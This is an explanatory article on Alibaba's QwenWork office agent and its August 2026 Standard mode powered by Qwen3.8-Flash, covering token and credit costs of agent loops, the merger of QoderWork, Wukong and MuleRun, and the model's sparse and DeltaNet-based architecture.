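# Qwen3.8-Flash in Alibaba's QwenWork and the launch of Standard mode

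## What QwenWork is and how an office agent uses tokens

QwenWork (千问办公) is a workplace AI agent from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. On 26 August 2026, Alibaba added a low-cost model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and made it available to all users through a new setting called Standard mode. Alibaba says that Standard mode can handle about 95% of daily tasks and that the more expensive Advanced mode is for complex ones, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026).

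An agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the rest of the job to the user. A QwenWork user uploads some files, describes the finished product and waits for a Word document, a slide deck or a working web page. Qoder, the Alibaba brand behind one of QwenWork's predecessors, sells the idea in almost the same way, saying that the user describes an outcome and the agent delivers it. Delivering the finished product is the hard part. *Qwen3.8，是千问办公的“塞尔达”吗？* (象先志, 2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes a July trial in which QwenWork made a sound 12-page deck on Alphabet's quarterly results in about seven minutes. But when asked to turn an article into an online document, it produced garbled text and never delivered the file.

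Alibaba opened a public beta of QwenWork in China on 3 August, with a web version and a desktop program that has direct access to the user's computer (Alibaba, 2026). It also planned a version inside DingTalk, its workplace messaging and collaboration app, which serves more than 20 million enterprises and organisations. There a user can ask in plain language for a summary of a group chat, a new document, a calendar entry or an email. The agent also generates images, video and audio, and builds web pages with a domain and a database. 香港商報's *阿里「千問辦公」國際版QwenWork開啟公測* (2026) reported on 26 August that an international edition was also in public beta.

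QwenWork is easy to confuse with the office assistant (办公助理) in the Qwen app, Alibaba's consumer chatbot. The assistant connects to notes, calendars and email, operates a browser, processes files and writes office documents, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026). The two products have similar features but differ more clearly in their intended customers and pricing. The office assistant is an extra inside a free consumer app and has its own paid plans, which TechNode (2026) found on the app's pricing page. QwenWork is a separate service with its own subscriptions, aimed at companies. *阿里旗下三大Agent产品全面整合，“千问办公”开启公测 AI办公智能体入口之争打响* (叶, 2026) reports that people inside Alibaba consider this business focus the most important difference between QwenWork and rival office agents. The link to DingTalk supports this focus, because the agent can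 use a company's messages, documents, approvals and knowledge bases.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a spreadsheet or send an email. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the model's input and runs the actions specified in the model's output.

A task begins when the harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the contents of any files. The model makes a plan and replies with a request for one action, such as opening a particular PDF. The harness checks that it has permission, opens the PDF and adds the text to everything it sent before. It then sends all of this back to the model, which reads the new material and picks the next action. The loop repeats until the model replies with a finished answer instead of another request. InfoQ's *OpenAI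 Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this loop as common to all AI agents. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division of labour in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the model does the reasoning at each step and the harness does everything else.

*千问说95%的办公任务标准模式就够了，实测结果有点微妙*, a trial published on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), shows the loop at work in QwenWork. The tester uploaded nine brokers' reports, including a duplicate planted under a different file name as a trap, and asked for a single written summary. QwenWork read all nine, noticed that two were identical, dropped one and continued with eight. Later, in Advanced mode, the agent made a slide and found that a title box overlapped the text beside it. It narrowed the box, darkened some pale lettering, exported the slide as an image and checked the layout again. Each of those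 corrections took at least one more pass through the loop.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes QwenWork as a harness for running Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship model. Because the harness and the model are separate, Alibaba can change one and keep the other.

That description, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, is a little narrow, because QwenWork users can also pick other models. For the August launch, Alibaba's model and product teams trained an office version of Qwen3.8-Flash for planning, tool choice and context compression, and paired it with a custom harness, according to 紫牛新闻's *千问办公推出全新模式，Agent迎来量大管饱时代* (2026).

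Users can extend the loop with skills and connectors. A skill is a saved set of instructions that lets an agent repeat a workflow. Alibaba Cloud's *Skills*, written for a predecessor of QwenWork, explains that a skill sets out the steps, the output format and the details to watch, so the user does not have to explain them every week. 凤凰网's *阿里“千问办公”开启公测* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who finishes a due-diligence report and saves the method as a skill for the whole team. A connector is an authorised link that lets an agent read from or act in another application. Qoder's release notes show that the same predecessor had connectors for Microsoft 365 and for looking up a company's shareholders and beneficial owners.

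The two often work together. Alibaba Cloud's *Develop and use SKILLs in Qwen Work* describes an online seller whose staff download sales figures by hand from several shopping platforms every day. The proposed skill gives the downloading to an automation flow, a script that repeats a fixed sequence of operations, and leaves the analysis to the model. A connector links QwenWork to the script. Alibaba Cloud's reason is that an agent that has to find its own way through business software makes mistakes, gets stuck in long, fruitless attempts, and calls the model again and again even for routine work. The company sells automation software, but the criticism is fair. A script can do in one action what might take an agent dozens of trips round the loop, each of which uses tokens.

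### Why rereading dominates

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token. The context is everything the model receives in one call, and the context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once. Qwen3.8-Flash has a context window of about 260,000 tokens, extendable to 1 million, according to *AI“打工搭子”又升级了！千问办公推出全新模式，Token消耗平均减少75%* (陈, 2026).

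A large context window lets an agent hold many reports at once, but reading them still uses tokens. The model itself keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the history again each time.

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of files, and each of 30 steps adds 2,000 tokens of requests and results. The model reads 20,000 tokens on the first call, 22,000 on the second and 78,000 on the thirtieth. When the job ends, the context holds 80,000 tokens, which fits easily in the window. But the 30 calls add up to 1.47 million input tokens, about 18 times the size of the final context.

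In general, an agent that starts with *S* tokens and adds *a* tokens at each of *n* steps reads *nS* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in all. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps in the same job to 60 would more than triple the total, to 4.74 million tokens. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in real agent applications. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that capping the context size does not solve the problem, because an agent can stay under the cap on every call and still read a large number of tokens in total.

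Caching makes this much less of a problem. A model processes text in order, and its work on any token depends only on what came before. The provider can therefore store that work and reuse it when the next context begins with the same text, so the model processes only the new tokens at the end. Providers pass on part of the saving, so they charge three main rates, which *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) sets out. Output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Fresh input costs less, and cached input costs the least.

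Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* lists the usual discounts for customers who call its models directly. Automatic caching typically cuts the price of reused input to 20% of the normal rate, but the system isn't guaranteed to find a match. Customers who set up the cache themselves typically pay 10% of the normal rate for reused input and 125% for the tokens they store. In the invented job, 78,000 of the 1.47 million input tokens are new and 1.39 million are repeats. The input would cost as much as about 356,000 tokens at the normal rate with perfect automatic caching, or about 237,000 with the cache that customers set up themselves.

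Repeats make up 94.7% of the input in that example, which is close to what researchers have measured. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports that in software engineering sessions, cached reading accounted for 94.75% of all tokens and output for 0.36%, or about 260 cached tokens for every token the model wrote. In the longer sessions, cached reading per turn grew from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. Of the requests to understand something, 73% used no tools, yet the median request of this kind still consumed 182,000 tokens. Office jobs may well be shorter than coding sessions, but a quick question at the end of a long QwenWork conversation would also use many tokens.

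At such volumes, cached reading costs a significant amount even at a steep discount. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined two collections of agent runs and found that, as contexts lengthened, cached reading grew from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one and from 30% to 73% in the other. With 100,000 tokens in the context, a simple text search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of fresh input, even if the search command and its result are short.

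The discount also depends on the harness leaving the start of the context unchanged. In applications that reorder or replace material at every turn, such as some research agents, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that reuse fell to 1% or lower. For the same reason, trimming old material can cost more than it saves. If the harness deletes 5,000 tokens from the start of a 60,000-token context, the other 55,000 no longer match the cache and are billed at full price on the next call. At a 90% discount, the deletion saves the equivalent of only 500 full-price tokens per call, so recovering the added cost would take about 100 calls. Compression is worthwhile when it removes a lot at once or when the context is close to overflowing.

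### From tokens to credits

Alibaba's subscriptions meter the use of models and tools in credits, so QwenWork users do not see a price per token. The number of credits a task takes depends on the model and how much work the task involves. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the Token Plan, one of these subscriptions, breaks down a single request to an older model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The last column here is derived from the other two.

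| Type of token | Tokens | Credits | Credits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 8,349 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Cached input | 40,794 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Output | 573 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

Cached input made up 82% of the tokens and 26% of the credits, while output made up about 1% of the tokens and 22% of the credits.

At these rates, the input for the hypothetical 30-step job would use about 44 credits. If the model also wrote 500 tokens at each step, the output would add 18, for a total of about 62. Without caching, the job would use more than 300. An allowance of 10,000 credits would cover about 160 such jobs with caching, or about 650 with a model priced at a quarter of these rates.

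That assumes the cheaper model needs no more steps. Doubling the steps to 60 would take about 156 credits, two and a half times as many, so a model at 40% of the price would then save nothing. Failed attempts use credits too. 象先志 reports that an early tester asked QwenWork for a web page with a 3D rocket simulation. Getting a usable result took two hours, three rounds of errors and 2,000 credits, as many as Alibaba gave each new user for signing up.

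Speed matters for a similar reason. The steps run largely one after another, so a delay in each reply adds up over the whole job. Standard mode took 10 minutes and 24 seconds to summarize the brokers' reports.

When 钛媒体's tester opened QwenWork, Standard mode was already selected and labeled "recommended". For users who keep that setting, the price and speed of Qwen3.8-Flash determine how much agent work a subscription covers.

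## From three agent products to QwenWork, March to August 2026

Alibaba built QwenWork from three agents it already offered. QoderWork ran on the user's computer, MuleRun ran in the cloud, and Wukong worked through a company's DingTalk account. By the summer of 2026, each could do much of what the others did.

### The three predecessors

QoderWork grew out of tools for programmers. 苗's *独家丨阿里两个秘密小组与悟空重组，目标并不是WorkBuddy* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces QoderWork to Q-Team, a group Alibaba set up in the first half of 2025. Q-Team released the coding agent Qoder that August. QoderWork applied the idea to office work, starting with an invitation-only test on 30 January 2026. Alibaba opened it to all Mac and Windows users on 3 March, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity*.

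The program could read and edit Excel and Word files on the user's disk. It ran complex tasks in a sandbox, a virtual environment meant to isolate them from the rest of the computer. CnTechPost reports that all operations ran locally and sent no data to the cloud. The actions may have run locally, but if the model was on Alibaba's servers, the program still had to send it the text of every file it read. Users could choose a cheap standard model tier for light work or a flagship tier for deeper analysis.

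Over the following months, Alibaba added a memory function, expert kits for finance, law and marketing, and links to DingTalk, WeChat and Feishu, ByteDance's rival workplace app. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told an internal meeting that QoderWork ranked first among the group's AI tools in daily users, weekly users and tokens consumed, as 杨 reports in *报道称阿里拟整合 QoderWork、悟空、MuleRun 三大 Agent 产品* (2026).

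Alibaba launched Wukong, an agent product designed for companies rather than individuals, on 17 March, a day after announcing a new AI business group called Alibaba Token Hub. According to CGTN, Wukong could coordinate several agents to edit documents, update spreadsheets, transcribe meetings and do research. It was available by invitation, as a desktop program or through DingTalk. Its main advantage was access to a company's DingTalk accounts, permissions and applications.

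Wukong was also the least finished of the three. 连线Insight's *AI办公，阿里得靠“千问办公”换个打法* (2026) repeats complaints from inside Alibaba, first published by another Chinese outlet, that Wukong confused adding text to a DingTalk document with overwriting the existing text. Some edits reportedly removed pictures or replaced the content with the word "loading". Such errors can do real damage to company documents, since the user may not notice the loss until much later.

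MuleRun was older than both. The S-Team built it under Chen Yusen, a security entrepreneur born in 1992 whose company had been bought by Alibaba Cloud. The team began testing it in August 2025, as 苗 reports, and it launched that September. It ran long tasks in the cloud and let people with no technical background hand over repetitive work. Chen preferred to rely mainly on standard operating procedures, with the language model in a supporting role. Alibaba Cloud later applied the same principle when it advised QwenWork users to leave routine downloads to a script.

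Most of MuleRun's growth came from abroad. 连线Insight reports that it had business users in 43 countries and regions, including Japan, Brazil and Mexico, and that 34% of users paid more than $200 a month. Paying users averaged 2.6 active working days and 13 tasks a week, or about five tasks per active day. These figures probably come from the company, but they suggest a small, committed group of customers rather than a mass audience.

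### Why Alibaba merged them

On 2 July, Alibaba confirmed that it was combining the three products, with QoderWork as the base and Chen in charge, according to 智东西's *突发！阿里AI产线大整合，92年陈宇森统管三大Agent* (2026). Chen had become chief executive of DingTalk and of the Wukong unit only in mid-June, in DingTalk's second change of leadership in 15 months, and had started to merge Wukong with MuleRun within a week.

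The immediate reason was duplication. A Caijing business magazine report, carried by 凤凰网 on 21 July, quotes an Alibaba insider as saying that separate teams had built products with similar aims and overlapping functions. The products competed with one another and split limited computing power and developers. Customers also had to work out which one they needed. Putting everything under the Qwen name, one of Alibaba's best-known AI brands, would make that choice easier.

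The insider thought the rivalry began in early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw set off a rush of similar products in China, but MuleRun had already been on the market for months by then. 苗 denies that Q-Team and S-Team were racing each other. According to 苗, one team served programmers and the other served users of long-running cloud agents, and their products became alike only as the whole market settled on agents for office work. 苗's account fits the release dates better. In either case, Alibaba was paying for the same features several times over by the middle of 2026.

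Competitors were also ahead. Monthly desktop visits to office agents in China passed 60 million in June, and 苗 gives these approximate shares:

| Company | Products counted | Visits in June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy, QClaw, Marvis | 32.62 million | 53.8% |
| ByteDance | TRAE IDE, Coze | 14.41 million | 23.8% |
| Alibaba | QoderWork, Wukong | 9.19 million | 15.2% |

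QoderWork brought in 7.88 million of Alibaba's visits, or 86%, which helps explain why it became the base. The table is more reliable for comparing rank than for measuring size. Caijing reports that Tencent's WorkBuddy alone had 13 million daily users in July, which is hard to reconcile with 21 million desktop visits in all of June unless the two counts measure different things.

Both rivals were consolidating too. Tencent was concentrating its resources on WorkBuddy. ByteDance announced on 30 July that it would merge the teams behind Feishu and the AI assistant Doubao, as Yicai reports in *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI*.

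Alibaba's executives decided in May and June that their best opportunity was the enterprise market, where DingTalk and Alibaba Cloud already had customers. 苗 writes that they agreed to judge the QwenWork team first on how well the agent worked and how well the team understood what companies needed, and not to judge it mainly on its number of business customers or monthly users in the short term. Wu and other senior executives attended the key meetings.

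### The difficulties people expected

Of the three products, QoderWork handled files and carried out actions on one person's computer, while the other two depended on the cloud or on shared company systems. 智东西 expected Alibaba to combine them in layers, with QoderWork as the user interface, MuleRun's engine for repeatable workflows in the middle, and DingTalk's company data and staff directory underneath. Such a design has to reconcile employees' wish to give the agent free access to local files with their employer's security rules. It also needs a single pricing system, since the personal and corporate products had separate ones.

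People close to DingTalk worried more about staff. One told Caijing that the products would be easy to integrate but that combining the staff would be hard, because each of the three products had its own team and Chen would have to redistribute their resources without driving anyone away. Existing customers were another concern. Alibaba replied that their services would upgrade seamlessly and they would lose none of their rights, according to 杨.

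Caijing puts DingTalk's 2025 revenue at more than 4 billion yuan, much of it from manufacturers, government bodies, schools and smaller traditional firms, while QwenWork had barely begun to earn money. Linking the two closely would give QwenWork a large customer base, but it would also mean changing a product that covers its costs to help one that does not yet.

Accounts differ on how much of the old products survived. Alibaba spoke of building on QoderWork, but 苗 describes a new product that combines technology from all three, none of which would continue separately. The first public version had clear traces of QoderWork. AI唱反调's *换台电脑数据就丢了？千问办公Qwen3.8的精致与局限* (2026), a review on TMTPost, found expert kits in the menu next to skills and connectors, along with scheduled tasks and a channel for messaging apps.

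The reviewer gave QwenWork six months of readership figures for a social media account, with a slump planted in April, and judged its calculations accurate. But the review's title is a question about whether users lose their data when they change computers, which is awkward in the first week of a product that was supposed to join a desktop agent to a cloud agent.

Alibaba's agent products soon overlapped again after the merger. On 27 August, less than four weeks after QwenWork's launch, Alibaba released a new version of its coding agent, Qoder, with the slogan "not just programming" and a "general" option beside the coding one. 钛媒体's *新Qoder“不止于编程”，阿里AI办公赛马又起* treats this as the return of internal competition in office AI.

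### The launch and the four tiers

A test version of QwenWork appeared quietly on 27 July, a week before the public beta of 3 August. The beta had personal and enterprise editions, both sold by subscription with credits. On top of the 2,000 sign-up credits, anyone who logged in during the first week could get another 500 to 2,000 a day, according to 凤凰网. A user who logged in on all seven days would have received 5,500 to 16,000 credits in total. Alibaba also promised a mobile app and an international edition, and the international edition followed later in the month.

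Users chose from four model tiers for each task: Economy, Basic, Advanced and Flagship. Alibaba presented the tiers as a way to match the model to the task's complexity, and let subscribers use Economy free for a limited time. It also offered individual users Qwen3.8-Max, separately from the tiers. The columnist 象先志 noted that this was the only model in the menu with a name of its own, and compared it to an exclusive game that gets people to buy a console, because its role was to attract users while other models supplied capability.

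Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026) reports that this made it the largest Qwen model to date. About 95 billion of the parameters, or 4%, are active for any one token. The model accepts text, images and video, and the hosted version takes up to 1 million tokens at once. Within a week of the announcement, Alibaba released the weights, the files needed to run the model elsewhere, but the released version handles only text and accepts fewer tokens at once.

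Alibaba trained the model partly inside QwenWork. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on tasks involving anything from one file to whole folders and lasting from a single session to several days. The reward system ran the model's code, graded its text and images against set criteria, and used agents to inspect the results. Alibaba also varied the tools and the harness so that the model would not depend on a single setup, and trained it to look at its finished pages and slides and correct any problems it saw.

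Qwen3.8-Max was strong but used many tokens. At launch it scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which put it fifth overall and 11 points above its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max. The cost per task more than doubled, from $0.54 to $1.13. Muse Spark 1.2, a competing model, scored 57 at $0.40 per task. Alibaba's price per token was low, at $2 per million for fresh input and $6 for output, but Qwen3.8-Max generated more tokens than its rivals, which offset much of that advantage and made it expensive to use for an office agent.

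### The first tests

The July trial that 象先志 summarized comes from 智东西's *千问办公悄悄上线！实测7分钟做好财报PPT，支持钉钉飞书直传* (2026), published on the day the test version appeared. The default model was a preview of Qwen3.8-Max.

For the slide deck, the tester supplied Alphabet's results for the second quarter of 2026. QwenWork divided the job into six parts: extract the data, write a script to build the slides, run it, verify the file, check and repair it, and deliver it. Seven minutes later it delivered a deck with 11 editable charts that was good enough to present. The tester compared the main figures with Alphabet's own report, including a 24% rise in revenue and an 82% rise in cloud revenue, and found no obvious errors.

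The tester next gave QwenWork a transcript of a podcast with OpenAI head Sam Altman. In two minutes, QwenWork wrote a summary with ten main topics. It asked for permission to use Feishu, then created a document there and sent it without the tester having to copy or paste anything.

The tester then asked QwenWork for a social media article. Its structure was sound, but the prose needed rewriting by hand, and every character came out garbled when QwenWork converted the article into a Feishu document. The connector had created a readable document from the podcast summary shortly before, so neither the link to Feishu nor the permissions can fully explain the failure. 智东西 attributed it to unstable encoding and format conversion.

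For the last job, QwenWork built an online electronics shop with eight illustrated products, search, filters, a shopping cart, coupons and an order confirmation page. The site was attractive and worked well. The job took 1 hour and 8 minutes, mostly because of steps such as generating the product pictures. For long stretches, so little appeared that the tester thought the task would fail.

The four jobs used about 1,000 credits in total, half the basic monthly allowance of the cheaper personal plan. At that average of 250 credits per job, the allowance would cover eight jobs a month. The jobs surely used different amounts, since the shop took much longer than the others, but the trial has no breakdown by job, so we don't know how many credits the garbled document used.

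象先志 is the only source for the 3D rocket simulation, and it identifies neither the tester nor the model. The simulation reportedly used 2,000 credits, exactly the sign-up allowance, so the figure may reflect the limit of the free credits as much as what the page required. The account is best read as an anecdote about retries.

Other users had equally mixed results with Qwen3.8 outside QwenWork. 象先志 cites a Reddit user who saw it fix a complicated software problem in ten minutes, but also saw it fall into repetitive loops after two or three exchanges. Another user found that it had assumed, only from the names in the code, that a project contained a particular design library. An agent that makes such a mistake early in a job can build on it for many steps.

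The columnist's main complaint was that QwenWork's customers pay for failed attempts, whereas suppliers of conventional software bear the cost of fixing bugs. Customers also can't tell how many credits went on useful steps and how many on errors. 象先志 wanted long tasks to have checkpoints, so that a job that failed after 50 minutes could resume instead of starting again, and wanted the agent to check the result before delivering it.

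These risks made the tier menu hard to use well. Suppose a run on a cheap tier costs a fraction *c* of a run on an expensive one and succeeds with probability *p*, while the expensive tier always succeeds. Trying the cheap tier first, and repeating the job on the expensive tier if it fails, costs *c* + (1 − *p*) on average, compared with 1 for going straight to the expensive tier. Trying the cheap tier first therefore saves credits on average whenever *p* is greater than *c*. For example, a tier at a quarter of the price is worth trying first on any job it completes more than a quarter of the time.

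That is a low bar, but the calculation counts only credits. If the online shop had failed on a cheap tier after an hour, the user would also have lost the hour. The calculation also assumes that the user notices the failure, which is easy with a page of garbled text and much harder with a wrong figure on slide nine. A new user also had no way of knowing *p*, and neither trial helped, since one used the Qwen3.8-Max preview and the other did not specify a model.

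In March, QoderWork users chose between two tiers. QwenWork users had four tiers and a named model to choose from, and could find out which suited a job only by spending credits to try them. Alibaba replaced the four tiers on 26 August, 23 days after QwenWork launched.

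## Why Qwen3.8-Flash is cheap to run: the design published in August 2026

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 August, the day Standard mode appeared. The same month it published a technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li et al., 2026), which describes the changes the team tried, the trade-offs of each and which ones it dropped. Much of the work concerns long contexts, and an office agent uses most of its tokens rereading them.

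### Three versions of the model

Only the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has detailed public documentation. It is an early preview of Qwen4's architecture, and outside engineers have since run it on their own machines.

Alibaba sells Qwen3.8-Flash through its API. Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the models, describes it as the official version based on Flash-Next, with built-in tools and a default context window of 1 million tokens. The open-weight version is limited to 262,144 tokens unless the operator applies a scaling technique. Launch coverage that gave Qwen3.8-Flash a window of about 260,000 tokens probably used the figure for the open-weight version.

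We know least about the office version in QwenWork, which the technical report does not cover. Alibaba tuned it for office tasks, and tuning normally changes a model's parameter values but not its layers. The savings from the model's structure should therefore apply to QwenWork too, but test scores from the other versions may not.

| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Flash | Office version |
|---|---|---|---|
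| Available through | Downloadable weights | Alibaba's API | QwenWork |
| Layer design | Full technical report | Based on Flash-Next | Presumably the same |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extendable to 1 million | 1 million tokens | No separate figure |
| Evidence on speed | Tests by outside engineers | One figure from Alibaba | Users' trials |

### The mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48. The first part of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second part transforms the token on its own. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next splits the second part into 512 small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the ten with the highest scores. One additional expert processes every token.

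The main model has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a study of open models on reasoning puzzles, counts 120.8 billion parameters in the routed experts, or about 97% of the main model. Each token uses just under 2% of these routed parameters. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter, which gives about 12 billion operations per token, compared with 190 billion for Qwen3.8-Max.

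This saving applies only to tokens that the model processes. In the hypothetical 30-step job described earlier, the 1.39 million repeated tokens came from the cache and did not go through the experts again. The experts therefore don't reduce the cost of those tokens, which comes from storing the history and consulting it for every new token.

The server also needs enough memory for all 125 billion parameters, since the next token may use any of the experts. With many users, it has to load most of the experts. If 100 tokens from different users each went to ten experts at random, a layer would use about 86% of its experts. But the server would load each expert once for all the tokens that use it, so a mixture of experts suits a busy service.

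### Gated DeltaNet

In ordinary attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights and takes a weighted average of the values. The server keeps the keys and values in memory, in what is called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Reusing them makes the discount on repeated input possible. But the cache grows with every token, and the model has to read all of it to produce each new token.

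In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet instead. A DeltaNet layer has a memory *S*, a table of numbers whose size never changes. Given a key, the memory returns a value. When a token arrives with query *q*, key *k* and value *v*, the layer updates the memory and reads from it:

| Step | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fade | *F* = *αS* | The whole memory weakens by the factor *α* |
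| Compare | *e* = *v* − *F*ᵀ*k* | The layer looks up *k* and finds the difference between the stored value and the new one |
| Write | *S*′ = *F* + *βke*ᵀ | The layer adds a share *β* of that difference under *k* |
| Read | *y* = *S*′ᵀ*q* | The layer looks up the query in the updated memory |

The layer calculates *α* and *β* from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the memory returns 10 for some key, and a token arrives with the same key and the value 20. If *α* is 0.9, the stored value fades to 9, which is 11 short of the new value. If *β* is 0.8, the layer adds 80% of that difference, or 8.8, and the memory now returns 17.8. A memory that only added values would return 30, and the error would grow each time the same key and value arrived.

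According to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, each DeltaNet layer has 48 value heads with a head dimension of 128. That makes 48 tables of 128 by 128, or about 786,000 numbers per layer, whether the history has 2,000 tokens or 200,000.

However, DeltaNet's fixed-size memory can't hold everything exactly. An agent may need an invoice number from a file it opened 50 steps ago, and DeltaNet may no longer have the exact number. Qiu and colleagues therefore kept attention in every fourth layer, where the model can still look up individual tokens.

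They tested this hybrid by comparing three smaller models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Each had 28 layers and was trained on 400 billion tokens with a 4,000-token context, then on 80 billion with a 32,000-token context. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of these used DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only 128 tokens at a time.

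| Design | Average of nine benchmarks | Mathematics (MATH) | Code in several languages (MultiPL-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.87 | 49.40 | 39.73 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 51.15 | 45.48 | 41.93 |
| DeltaNet hybrid | 53.81 | 53.98 | 47.48 |

The DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks and lost on EvalPlus, a coding test, by 49.71 to 51.01. The higher scores are surprising for a design that is cheaper to run, and Qiu and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate which component produced each gain. The benchmarks mostly use short questions, so they are weak evidence of how the design performs in an agent with a long history.

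Another experiment shows why a cheap design needs testing after all training is complete. Removing position information from the attention layers made little difference in pretraining, but after post-training that variant was much more likely to keep writing without stopping, so the team kept the position information. Endless output would quickly cancel any saving in an agent billed for every output token.

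### Qwen Sparse Attention

The other 12 layers started with full attention. Late in pretraining, Alibaba replaced it with Qwen Sparse Attention, which uses only a small selection of the history for each new token.

Take an agent with 200,000 tokens of history. Each sparse layer has an indexer, a small search mechanism with its own queries and keys. The indexer averages the keys of every four consecutive tokens, which reduces 200,000 keys to 50,000 block keys. For each new token it computes four short queries and scores every block *b*:

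score(*b*) = Σ max(0, *q*ₕ · *k*_b), summed over the four queries *h*

A query that matches the block raises the block's score, while one that points away from it counts as zero and so can't cancel out another query's match.

The layer keeps the 512 highest-scoring blocks, which contain 2,048 tokens, about 1% of the history. It also includes up to three tokens at the end that do not yet fill a block, then runs ordinary attention over the selection. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), by the developers of the serving software SGLang, explains that the averaged keys serve only as an index and that attention uses the original keys and values.

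The other 99% of the history stays in the cache. Each sparse layer selects again for every new token, so a contract clause that the model skips for one token can still be selected for a later one. By contrast, when a harness compresses the context, the model can no longer use the deleted text.

With a context of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per number, full attention would read about 410 MB of keys and values per layer for each new token. The sparse layer reads about 17 MB, made up of 13 MB of block keys and 4 MB of selected keys and values. This is about 4% of the full amount rather than 1%, because the indexer has to scan one key for every four tokens of history. That scan accounts for three quarters of the reading and grows with the context. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* argues that the work of attention stops growing once the context exceeds the budget of 2,048 tokens, but this is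 true only of the attention step, not the indexer.

Alibaba first trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate full attention, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Switching on sparse attention at that point caused a clear drop in performance. The team then trained the model and indexer together for 8,000 steps, on about 200 billion tokens in 256,000-token sequences, and performance recovered.

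Qiu and colleagues compared the result with a version of Flash-Next that kept full attention. The sparse version averaged 76.8 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for the full-attention version. It was ahead on seven of the eight and 0.7 points behind on the multilingual test, MMMLU. The differences are small, but there's no sign that sparse attention hurts performance on short tasks.

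Tests with long documents are harder. RULER measures whether a model can find and use information in very long texts. In the version of MRCR used here, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them.

| Test and context length | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128,000 tokens | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128,000 to 256,000 | 99.81 | 99.62 |
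| RULER, 256,000 to 512,000 | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512,000 to 1 million | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 128,000 | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256,000 | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512,000 | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1 million | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Sparse attention scores a little over one point lower than full attention on MRCR up to 256,000 tokens, and higher beyond that. But both versions' scores collapse somewhere between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. An agent comparing eight drafts of the same contract would face a similar problem. Alibaba may have trained the hosted version further for its longer window, but with the open weights, a context of 1 million tokens is much better for finding one distinctive fact than for telling similar passages apart.

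*LOCKS* (2026), a paper on a competing selection method, tested much smaller budgets on mathematics problems. With 512 selected tokens, a quarter of the normal budget, sparse attention scored 86.7% on a set of competition problems. With 64, it scored 66.7%. On easier problems, scores ranged from 94% to 100% and were highest with the smallest budget, so those differences are probably noise. Each question got only one attempt. The results suggest that the indexer ranks the most useful tokens near the top, at least in mathematics.

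### Memory for a long history

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads but does not shrink the cache, because the model might have to read any of the old tokens later. The memory saving comes from DeltaNet, which leaves only 12 of the 48 layers with a cache that grows.

In each of those 12 layers, a token has two keys and two values of 256 numbers each. That makes 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at two bytes per number. The second row below is for a hypothetical model with the same kind of attention in all 48 layers.

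| Layers with a growing cache | Per token | At 200,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24.6 KB | 4.9 GB | 24.6 GB |
| 48 | 98.3 KB | 19.7 GB | 98.3 GB |

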